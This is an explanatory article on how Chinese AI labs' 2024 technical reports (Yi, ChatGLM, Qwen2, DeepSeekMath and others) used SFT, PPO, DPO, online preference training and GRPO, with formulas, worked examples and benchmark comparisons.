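# Post-training methods in Chinese AI labs' 2024 reports: DPO, online reinforcement learning and GRPO

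## The training methods available at the start of 2024

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a large language model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used 3.1 trillion tokens to pre-train the models it describes in *Yi* (2024). A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers.

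Four Chinese developers, 01.AI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, published reports in 2024 that describe their post-training in unusual detail. Much of that training builds on American research. OpenAI researchers devised proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the training method behind ChatGPT, and a team based mainly at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023.

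### From text predictor to chat model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the post-training method that became standard. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model at the time, and a team of about 40 contractors.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The training task is still next-token prediction, but on the example answers. SFT gets a model to behave like an assistant, but good example answers are expensive to write, and the model doesn't learn from them how much worse another answer would have been.

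Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the next step collects comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a language model with its output layer changed so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. The fitting assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

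$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

Reward-model scores are a rough proxy for human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people whose data they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy. It is also hard to predict which reward model will train a good chat model. Alibaba's team concluded in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better model after reinforcement learning.

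The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever text happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model:

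$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.04$, an answer that has become about 148 times as probable (a rise of 5 in natural logarithm) loses 0.2 points of reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from producing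 only a few high-scoring answers.

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Alibaba's first *Qwen Technical Report* (September 2023) describes the same sequence of SFT, reward-model training and PPO.

### PPO and its four models

PPO was the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it for general use and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

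1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities needed for the KL penalty.
3. A value model predicts, at every token, what the final reward will be. Comparing these predictions with the actual outcome gives each token an advantage, a measure of how much better things went than expected.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It also corrects the value model's predictions.
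5. The updated policy writes fresh answers, and the round starts again.

The fourth step needs a brake, because several updates on one batch can wreck the policy. PPO's brake is a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was generated. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with positive advantage once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and stops rewarding decreases for a token with negative advantage once it falls to 0.8 times. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping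 and −0.39 without any limit on policy changes. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty in RLHF limits its total distance from the SFT model.

PPO therefore keeps four models in memory, which the first Qwen report lists as the policy, reference, reward and value models. The policy and value models are being trained, so they also need memory for gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

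The value model supplies a baseline, because a raw reward means little unless you know how hard the prompt was. Suppose a 300-token answer ends with a reward of 0.9. If the value model predicted 0.4 after 100 tokens, the simplest form of the advantage at that point is +0.5. If it predicted 0.9 after 200 tokens, the advantage there is zero, and the credit goes to what the policy wrote earlier. Subtracting a good baseline makes the updates much less noisy.

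The main difficulty is getting a good baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which may make it difficult to train a value model that is accurate at every token. In the example above, apart from the small KL penalties along the way, the only evidence about the prediction made after 100 tokens arrives 200 tokens later and depends on everything written in between. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it requires considerable memory and computation.

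Labs had partial remedies for the difficulty of training a value model. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it from the reward model, which was already trained to score answers. Alibaba's team kept the policy fixed for the first 50 steps and trained only the value model. DeepSeek removed the value model in its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

### DPO: learning from pairs directly

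DPO removes more than that. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same KL-penalized objective and used a known fact about it: for any reward $r$, the best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

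The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. When two answers to one prompt go into the preference formula above, only the difference in reward counts, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize on preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

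- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one ("loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
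- $h(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability against the reference: positive if the policy now makes the answer more probable, negative if less.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the tie to the reference, as in the KL penalty.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

The policy equals the reference at the start of training, so $h$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss on one pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference and lowers the rejected answer's by 1, with $\beta = 0.1$ the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss falls to about 0.554.

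The preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely, but the loss falls only modestly because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would reduce the loss to about 0.20, leaving much less to gain from moving further from the reference. Each update is also scaled by a weight, which is 0.5 at the start, about 0.43 after the shift, and above 0.5 when the policy favors the rejected answer more than the reference does.

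The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a preferred answer down by 1 and a rejected answer down by 4 also give a loss of 0.554. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely.

DPO is attractive in practice because it needs no value model or reward model in the training loop, only the policy and the reference model. 01.AI's team removed the reference model from the loop too, by computing its log-probabilities before each round and storing them (*Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, 2024). DPO's performance at scale was uncertain. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, but with models of at most 6 billion parameters. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) later measured a slight advantage for PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model.

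### Offline and online training

Offline training uses answers collected beforehand, while online training uses answers sampled from the model as it changes. PPO is online because every round begins with new answers. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues presented it, is offline. The SFT model generates pairs of answers, people label them, and training uses that fixed set.

The DPO loss can be used offline, on answers collected in advance, or online, on answers the model writes during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models both ways with a loss closely related to DPO's, changing only where the answers came from. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online form of DPO in which the current policy writes two answers, another language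 model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the usual DPO loss.

The choice between stored and newly sampled answers matters more as training goes on. At first the policy is nearly the same as the SFT model, so stored answers look much like the ones it would write now, but this similarity fades as the policy changes. A stored pair may then penalize a mistake the policy has stopped making, while its new mistakes are missing from the data and go uncorrected. Shao and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned a model on correct answers to mathematics questions. Sampling from the current model and sampling from the original SFT model gave similar results early on, but sampling from the current model gave clearly better results later.

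DPO also does worse when the starting model is far from the preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared the two methods on programming problems. DPO scored 12.8% from a starting model close to the preference data and 0.24% from one further away, while PPO fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

Tang and colleagues found that online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL distance from the SFT model on all four of their datasets, even though the model that judged the online answers had learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy. Neither the narrower range of the stored answers nor their lower quality convincingly explained the gap. They used open datasets and did not test leading models, so the size of the effect in a commercial system is uncertain.

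The model that writes the training answers may not need to be refreshed at every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated the difference between offline and online training as a matter of degree, set by the number of updates between refreshes. Offline DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 47.4% to 53.7%. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9%, and the two methods that refreshed at every update, online DPO and GRPO, came within a point of that. The gap between offline and online training was far larger on open-ended instructions, where offline DPO had a win rate of 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%.

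Labs still had good reason to train offline. Hou and colleagues report that generating answers generally takes more than 80% of PPO's training time, whereas DPO on stored answers runs much like SFT. For Yi-Lightning, 01.AI first ran DPO on a fixed dataset, then added two rounds of training on new answers. In each round, the latest model generated 16 answers per prompt, and 01.AI paired them with the help of a reward model and trained again. 01.AI calls these rounds online, but because the answers were refreshed only twice, they are close to the offline end of the range Lanchantin and colleagues describe.

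### The reports, by month

All of these appeared in 2024:

- **February:** DeepSeekMath, by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek
- **March:** *Yi*, from 01.AI
- **April:** ChatGLM-RLHF, by Hou and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University
- **May:** DeepSeek-V2, from DeepSeek
- **June:** GLM-4, from Zhipu AI
- **July:** Qwen2, from Alibaba
- **December:** Yi-Lightning from 01.AI, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek

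## DPO and PPO in the Yi, ChatGLM and Qwen2 reports

01.AI used neither PPO nor DPO for the chat models it describes in *Yi*, but it was using DPO by December 2024. Zhipu AI tried both methods on ChatGLM, and Alibaba chose DPO for Qwen2. Of the three companies, only Zhipu published a direct comparison of the two methods.

### Yi: fewer than 10,000 dialogues

01.AI's engineers fine-tuned Yi on fewer than 10,000 multi-turn dialogues. They checked every dialogue themselves and revised the set repeatedly based on user feedback. In their preliminary experiments, a small hand-annotated dataset had worked better than open datasets of several hundred thousand entries.

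Training took 300 steps of 64 sequences each, or 19,200 sequences. If each sequence held one dialogue, the model went through the dataset about twice. To choose the data mixture, the engineers tried using all the relevant data for each skill, half of it, a quarter, and so on down to a sixty-fourth, and compared the results on validation data and in-house human evaluations.

The Yi report mentions DPO only when discussing infrastructure, as one of the jobs that 01.AI's training software could run. On its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI says it trained the released chat models with SFT alone. It expected the models' varied answers to be useful for reinforcement learning later.

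Yi is therefore weak evidence of a turn to DPO and better evidence of how far careful SFT could go. In December 2023, the 34-billion-parameter Yi chat model had a rating of 1110 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1117, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, had 1077.

01.AI fine-tuned Yi-1.5, released in May 2024, on 3 million samples, according to the model card *Yi 1.5 34B Chat*. That is at least 300 times as many as it used for Yi.

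### ChatGLM: making human preferences usable

Hou and colleagues at Zhipu began with 221,866 human comparisons. Annotators chose the better overall of two answers to a prompt, considering both helpfulness and safety. The team had already removed prompts that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to score length instead of quality. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into buckets by their difference in length, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. Suppose that among pairs differing by 50 to 100 tokens, the longer answer won 600 times and the shorter one 400 times. After dropping 200 of the pairs that the longer answer won, length would not predict the winner within that bucket. Narrower buckets remove more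 of the bias.

Another problem is that reward-model scores aren't comparable between prompts. The reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so nothing fixes the general level of its scores. It might give typical role-play answers a 3 and typical mathematics answers a −1, and then a poor piece of role-play would outscore an excellent solution. Hou and colleagues generated one reference answer $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each prompt before training and subtracted its score:

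$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. In the example, a role-play answer that scores 2.5 now gets −0.5 before the penalty, while a mathematics answer that scores −0.2 gets +0.8. DeepSeek's GRPO makes a similar comparison, but with a group of answers.

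Rewards rose similarly with and without the subtraction, but the subtraction improved stability. Rewards started near zero, because the policy's first answers were about as good as the reference answers, and the team didn't need the usual rescaling of rewards.

Reinforcement learning also damaged some of what the model had learned in SFT. When asked who it was, the model now called itself "an AI assistant" instead of "ChatGLM". It also sometimes produced invalid JSON, a structured format that other software reads. Hou and colleagues therefore mixed a small number of human-written examples into every training step and added the ordinary SFT loss on them. These examples were meant to preserve particular behaviors, while the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in general. Hou and colleagues did not publish a comparison with and without this loss, so its effect is unknown.

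### ChatGLM's version of DPO

Zhipu left the DPO loss unchanged but built its training pairs with its reward model, scoring generated answers and pairing better ones with worse ones. Rafailov and colleagues had trained directly on human-labeled pairs.

Building new training pairs from reward-model scores takes computation instead of annotators' time, but the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. Using these scores makes Zhipu's comparison of DPO with PPO more informative, because both methods relied on them.

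DPO was much easier to run than PPO. PPO on the 32-billion-parameter model needed at least eight servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for two or three days. They spent most of that time generating answers, since a 400-token answer takes 400 passes through the network, one after another. In pre-training and SFT, developers can spread a model's layers over many chips like stations on an assembly line, but during generation many of those chips would be idle until the next token was ready. Zhipu's engineers had to give up this arrangement for PPO but could keep it for DPO, which uses answers that already exist.

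### PPO against DPO

Hou and colleagues tested the models on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| ChatGLM-32B | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

DPO and PPO both improved on SFT at both model sizes. DPO achieved about 70% of PPO's gain on the smaller model and about 80% on the larger one, so a lab short of chips or engineers could reasonably choose DPO.

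PPO's lead over DPO is small and could be noise, especially since Hou and colleagues report only one score per model and no margin of error. On the 32B model, DPO scored higher in four of the eight categories (writing, open-ended questions, role-play and mathematics), PPO scored higher in three, and they tied in one. PPO led overall largely because of its scores in logic (6.02 against 5.60) and advanced Chinese (6.97 against 6.41).

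Hou and colleagues also list scores for another lab's model, DeepSeek-67B-Chat, which rose from 6.43 to 6.69 with DPO, a gain close to that of ChatGLM-32B. This suggests that DPO's benefit did not depend on Zhipu's particular data or reward model. However, the DeepSeek model's logic score fell from 5.79 to 5.41.

Longer answers may explain part of the gains, because GPT-4 tends to score them higher. The 32B model's answers averaged 306 tokens after SFT, 411 after DPO and 380 after PPO, despite the length balancing. DPO also lengthened the 6B model's answers, from 255 tokens to 428, but PPO shortened them to 237 and still got the higher score. Length can't explain PPO's gain in the 6B model, and this is the best evidence in the report that PPO had an effect that DPO did not. Hou and colleagues write that all the models' answers became longer, but their figures for the 6B model contradict this.

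The human evaluation compared PPO only with SFT. Annotators judged pairs of answers from the 32B models on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 in each of eight subjects. PPO won 30% of the comparisons and SFT won 15%, so PPO won two-thirds of those that weren't ties. The other 55% were ties, partly because Hou and colleagues told annotators to call a tie unless one answer was clearly better.

The improvement was mainly in style-heavy tasks. PPO won 40% of the comparisons and lost 8% in creative writing, but won only 16% and lost 14% in mathematics. Programming improved more than mathematics, with 22% wins and 6% losses, but those prompts mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software. Hou and colleagues report that the reward model still had trouble finding errors in code.

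The reward model's accuracy helps explain this pattern. The 32B version matched people's choices on 65% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It reached only 68% on its own training data, so more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped much. A signal this noisy can still be useful, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but consistent mistakes don't cancel out. A reward model that favors length or polish will push the policy further in that direction with every update, and its scores carry little information about whether a proof is correct.

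*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, June 2024) refers to the earlier work on PPO and DPO but does not specify which of them trained GLM-4, Zhipu's next flagship. It describes GLM-4's post-training as mostly SFT followed by RLHF. Most of the alignment came from SFT, which worked best with real human prompts and interactions. RLHF then helped with unwanted refusals, safety, answers that mixed two languages, and coherence over long conversations. The May version of GLM-4 scored 8.00 on a revised AlignBench, up from 7.66 for the January version, but Zhipu had also improved the pre-training.

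### Qwen2: pairs from checks, then from the model itself

Alibaba's team wanted to rely less on human annotators for Qwen2. People still ranked answers from Qwen models of several sizes, but the team generated much of the data automatically (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*). For SFT, the team trained on more than 500,000 examples, going through them twice.

For mathematics, a model generated several solutions to each problem with a known answer. The team used solutions that reached the right answer and that the model also rated as reasonable as SFT examples. It also made preference pairs, with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

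For code, the models wrote both solutions and test cases, and the team ran the solutions against the tests. It used the results to choose SFT examples and form preference pairs. This is less reliable than checking a known answer, because a faulty test can reject a correct program. The team extended the method to instructions with checkable conditions. If a prompt set a length limit, for example, a model wrote a short Python function to check whether the answer met it.

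In these cases a rule-based reward determines the pairs. This avoids the weakness that Hou and colleagues found, since a solution is preferred because it passed a check, not because it reads better. However, the check can pass faulty reasoning, since a solution can reach 12 through two errors that cancel out. This is presumably why the team also had a model judge the reasoning.

Alibaba then ran DPO in two stages. The offline stage used a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online stage, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on that pair with the DPO loss. The next round used answers from the updated policy. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of answers per prompt or the number of rounds.

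They also publish no test that isolates either stage of DPO. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model scored 69.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 42.5% for the Qwen1.5 chat model of the same size. Part of that improvement comes from better pre-training, since the base model's score rose from 34.1% to 51.1%. The gain from base to chat model also grew, from about 8 points to about 18, but it includes the effect of SFT as well as both DPO stages, and the base and chat models may not have been tested with the same prompts. Yang and colleagues credit both pre-training and post-training for Qwen2's results on instruction following and human preferences.

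### Limiting lost skills with the Online Merging Optimizer

Like Zhipu, Alibaba's team encountered the loss of skills that researchers often call the alignment tax. Zhipu mixed SFT examples into the training data, while Alibaba changed the optimizer, the rule that turns each training signal into changes to the model's parameters. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

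They started from the observation that averaging the parameters of the SFT model and the finished RLHF model brings back lost skills but gives up much of the improvement in preference scores. So they merged a little at every step instead of once at the end:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

- $\theta_t$ is the policy's parameters after step $t$.
- $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change that an ordinary optimizer would make at this step.
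- $\tau$ is the total change that SFT made to the pre-trained model's parameters.
- $F$ keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the rest to zero.
- $\alpha$ is the weight of the pull in the direction of SFT.

Each step therefore follows the preference data but also repeats a tiny part of what SFT did. The weight $\alpha$ has to be tiny because this part is added at every step. The best average benchmark score came at $\alpha = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, while large values made training unstable. Training remained stable even when $F$ discarded 99.95% of each update.

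Lu and colleagues tested the method with offline DPO on about 61,000 public preference pairs. They reported the average score on 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. In the table, the standard optimizer is AdamW, and the merging results are for the version that did best overall.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | DPO, standard optimizer | DPO, online merging |
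|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | MT-Bench | 4.37 | 4.59 | 4.83 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | MT-Bench | 6.97 | 7.18 | 7.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | Benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.04 | 8.23 |

The gains from online merging are consistent but small. There was also little lost performance to recover, because DPO with the standard optimizer did not lower the benchmark average of any of the three models. It did lower scores on particular skills, and merging restored only some of them. On the 7B model, the score for avoiding unwanted switches between languages fell from 75.0 to 71.7 with the standard optimizer but was 75.8 with merging. On the 1.8B model, the score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 with the standard optimizer and to 65.8 with merging.

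Merging helped most when the KL penalty was very weak. With $\beta = 0.001$, the standard optimizer lowered the 7B model's MT-Bench score to 6.25, below where it had started, while a second version of the merging optimizer kept it above 6.9. The benefit also depends on the loss, since both versions of merging lowered the benchmark average with IPO, a relative of DPO. The method also takes extra memory because the optimizer must store $\tau$, which is as large as the model.

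Yang and colleagues used the optimizer in Qwen2's RLHF training but give no results for it. Lu and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test it with online DPO, so how much it helped a 72-billion-parameter model is unknown.

### What 01.AI changed for Yi-Lightning

The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes a much longer post-training process than 01.AI's earlier one. SFT had two stages, the first using 1.3 million samples, mainly for mathematics and coding, and the second using 300,000 samples that were more general. Offline DPO and two online rounds followed. 01.AI names Qwen2 as one inspiration for this sequence.

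01.AI trained its reward model first on public preference data and then on its own annotators' judgments. It tested each public dataset by training a separate reward model on it, and kept the dataset only if that model did well on in-house benchmarks. Annotators scored answers on several criteria, which for code were instruction following, correctness and style. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discarded pairs whose scores were too close.

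It applied a similar rule when using the reward model to choose pairs for offline DPO. If a reward model is often wrong, a small gap between two answers' scores is weak evidence that one is better, while a large gap is more likely to reflect a real difference in quality. The drawback is that the policy trains on fewer pairs in which one answer is only slightly better.

Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in October 2024 in sixth place, with a rating of 1287 against 1285 for the May version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. 01.AI calls learning from human feedback key to that result. But it gives no scores for the model before DPO or between the rounds, and by then it had also changed the architecture, the pre-training data and the SFT data.

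## GRPO, from DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 to train a mathematics model. GRPO keeps PPO's online loop and clipping but drops the value model. Its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question, whereas Zhipu's ChatGLM used the score of one reference answer. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its general chat models and its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

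### One training step

For each question $x$, a step of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$.
2. A reward model or a rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm then raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities, with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

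In symbols, the advantage and the objective are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\Bigg]$$

- $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$.
- $\rho_{i,t}$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are the probability ratio, the clipping range and the KL coefficient, as in PPO.
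- $D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy.

Suppose the policy generates four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal.

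PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, which keeps the advantage simple to compute. The term $D$ is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, $D$ is about 0.19, or 0.008 after multiplying by a $\beta$ of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that PPO's penalty accumulates over the tokens of an answer and may therefore discourage long answers.

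GRPO has no value model, so it needs three models in memory instead of four, or two if a rule supplies the reward. But the policy has to generate many answers to each question. The advantage estimate is also cruder, since a sound first step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake that follows it.

Shao and colleagues also tried a version that scores each reasoning step. They normalized the step scores across the group, then gave each token the sum of the normalized scores for its step and all later steps. If a two-step solution has normalized scores of 0.8 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get −0.4 and tokens in the second get −1.2.

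### DeepSeekMath's results

Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. They sampled 64 answers per question from the policy, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. Because they updated the policy only once per batch, $\rho$ was always 1 and the clipping never took effect.

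| Benchmark | Questions of this kind in GRPO training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | Yes | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | No | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | No | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The GRPO questions came only from the English data, but scores improved about as much on the Chinese benchmarks as on the English ones. The policy had therefore learned more than patterns specific to two benchmarks.

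The rewards came from a trained reward model, even though a rule could check the answer to every question. The reward model's training data came from rule-based checks of correctness. The model could give partial credit to a nearly correct solution, but it could also make errors that a rule would have avoided.

A reward model can also become outdated as the policy changes. In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, and reset the reference model to the current policy. They did this twice, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

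### Whether the training added ability

Shao and colleagues also tested the model with $K$ tries at each question. Majority-vote accuracy counts a question as solved if the most common answer is correct, while Pass@K requires only that at least one of the $K$ answers be correct. GRPO raised majority-vote accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH but not Pass@K.

Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, giving the right answer 25 times and the same wrong answer 30 times, so the majority vote is wrong. If training raises the number of right answers to 40, the vote becomes correct, but Pass@64 doesn't change because it requires only one right answer. Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO had made correct answers more likely without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. They suspected that their setup was partly responsible, because it used only questions from the SFT data and a simple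 sampling method.

Later work gives this reading some support. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that all the pre-trained models they examined could already solve mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent gain from training was also recovery from a bad prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when given the bare question, but 7.9% with the question wrapped in the template from DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning brought the model to about 40% from either starting point. The gain is about 32 points when measured from the template score, but only about 7 when measured from the bare-question score, which is the better comparison.

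In another of their experiments, training only on GSM8K's easy questions nearly doubled the same model's accuracy on harder tests. They took this as a sign that training had reinforced reasoning the model already had, since grade-school problems contain little new knowledge. A small Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning until they had pre-trained it on more mathematical text.

DeepSeek's later results are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pre-trained model, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek describes new strategies emerging during training, such as checking earlier steps. Liu and colleagues found similar self-checking in the pre-trained model, and also found that more self-checking in R1-Zero did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. But neither finding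 shows whether the pre-trained model could have reached the same answers with enough tries. R1-Zero's answers could also be at least 32 times as long as DeepSeekMath's, so the 2024 Pass@K result may not apply to it.

### GRPO against rejection sampling and PPO

Shao and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat both the offline version and the stronger online version, and it did best with step-level rewards.

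DeepSeekMath attributes GRPO's lead over rejection sampling to penalizing wrong answers and varying the size of each update with the reward. Rejection sampling ignores wrong answers and reinforces all correct ones equally. However, GRPO scored answers with a reward model in this comparison, while rejection sampling used a rule, so the algorithm was not the only difference. The experiment included neither PPO nor DPO.

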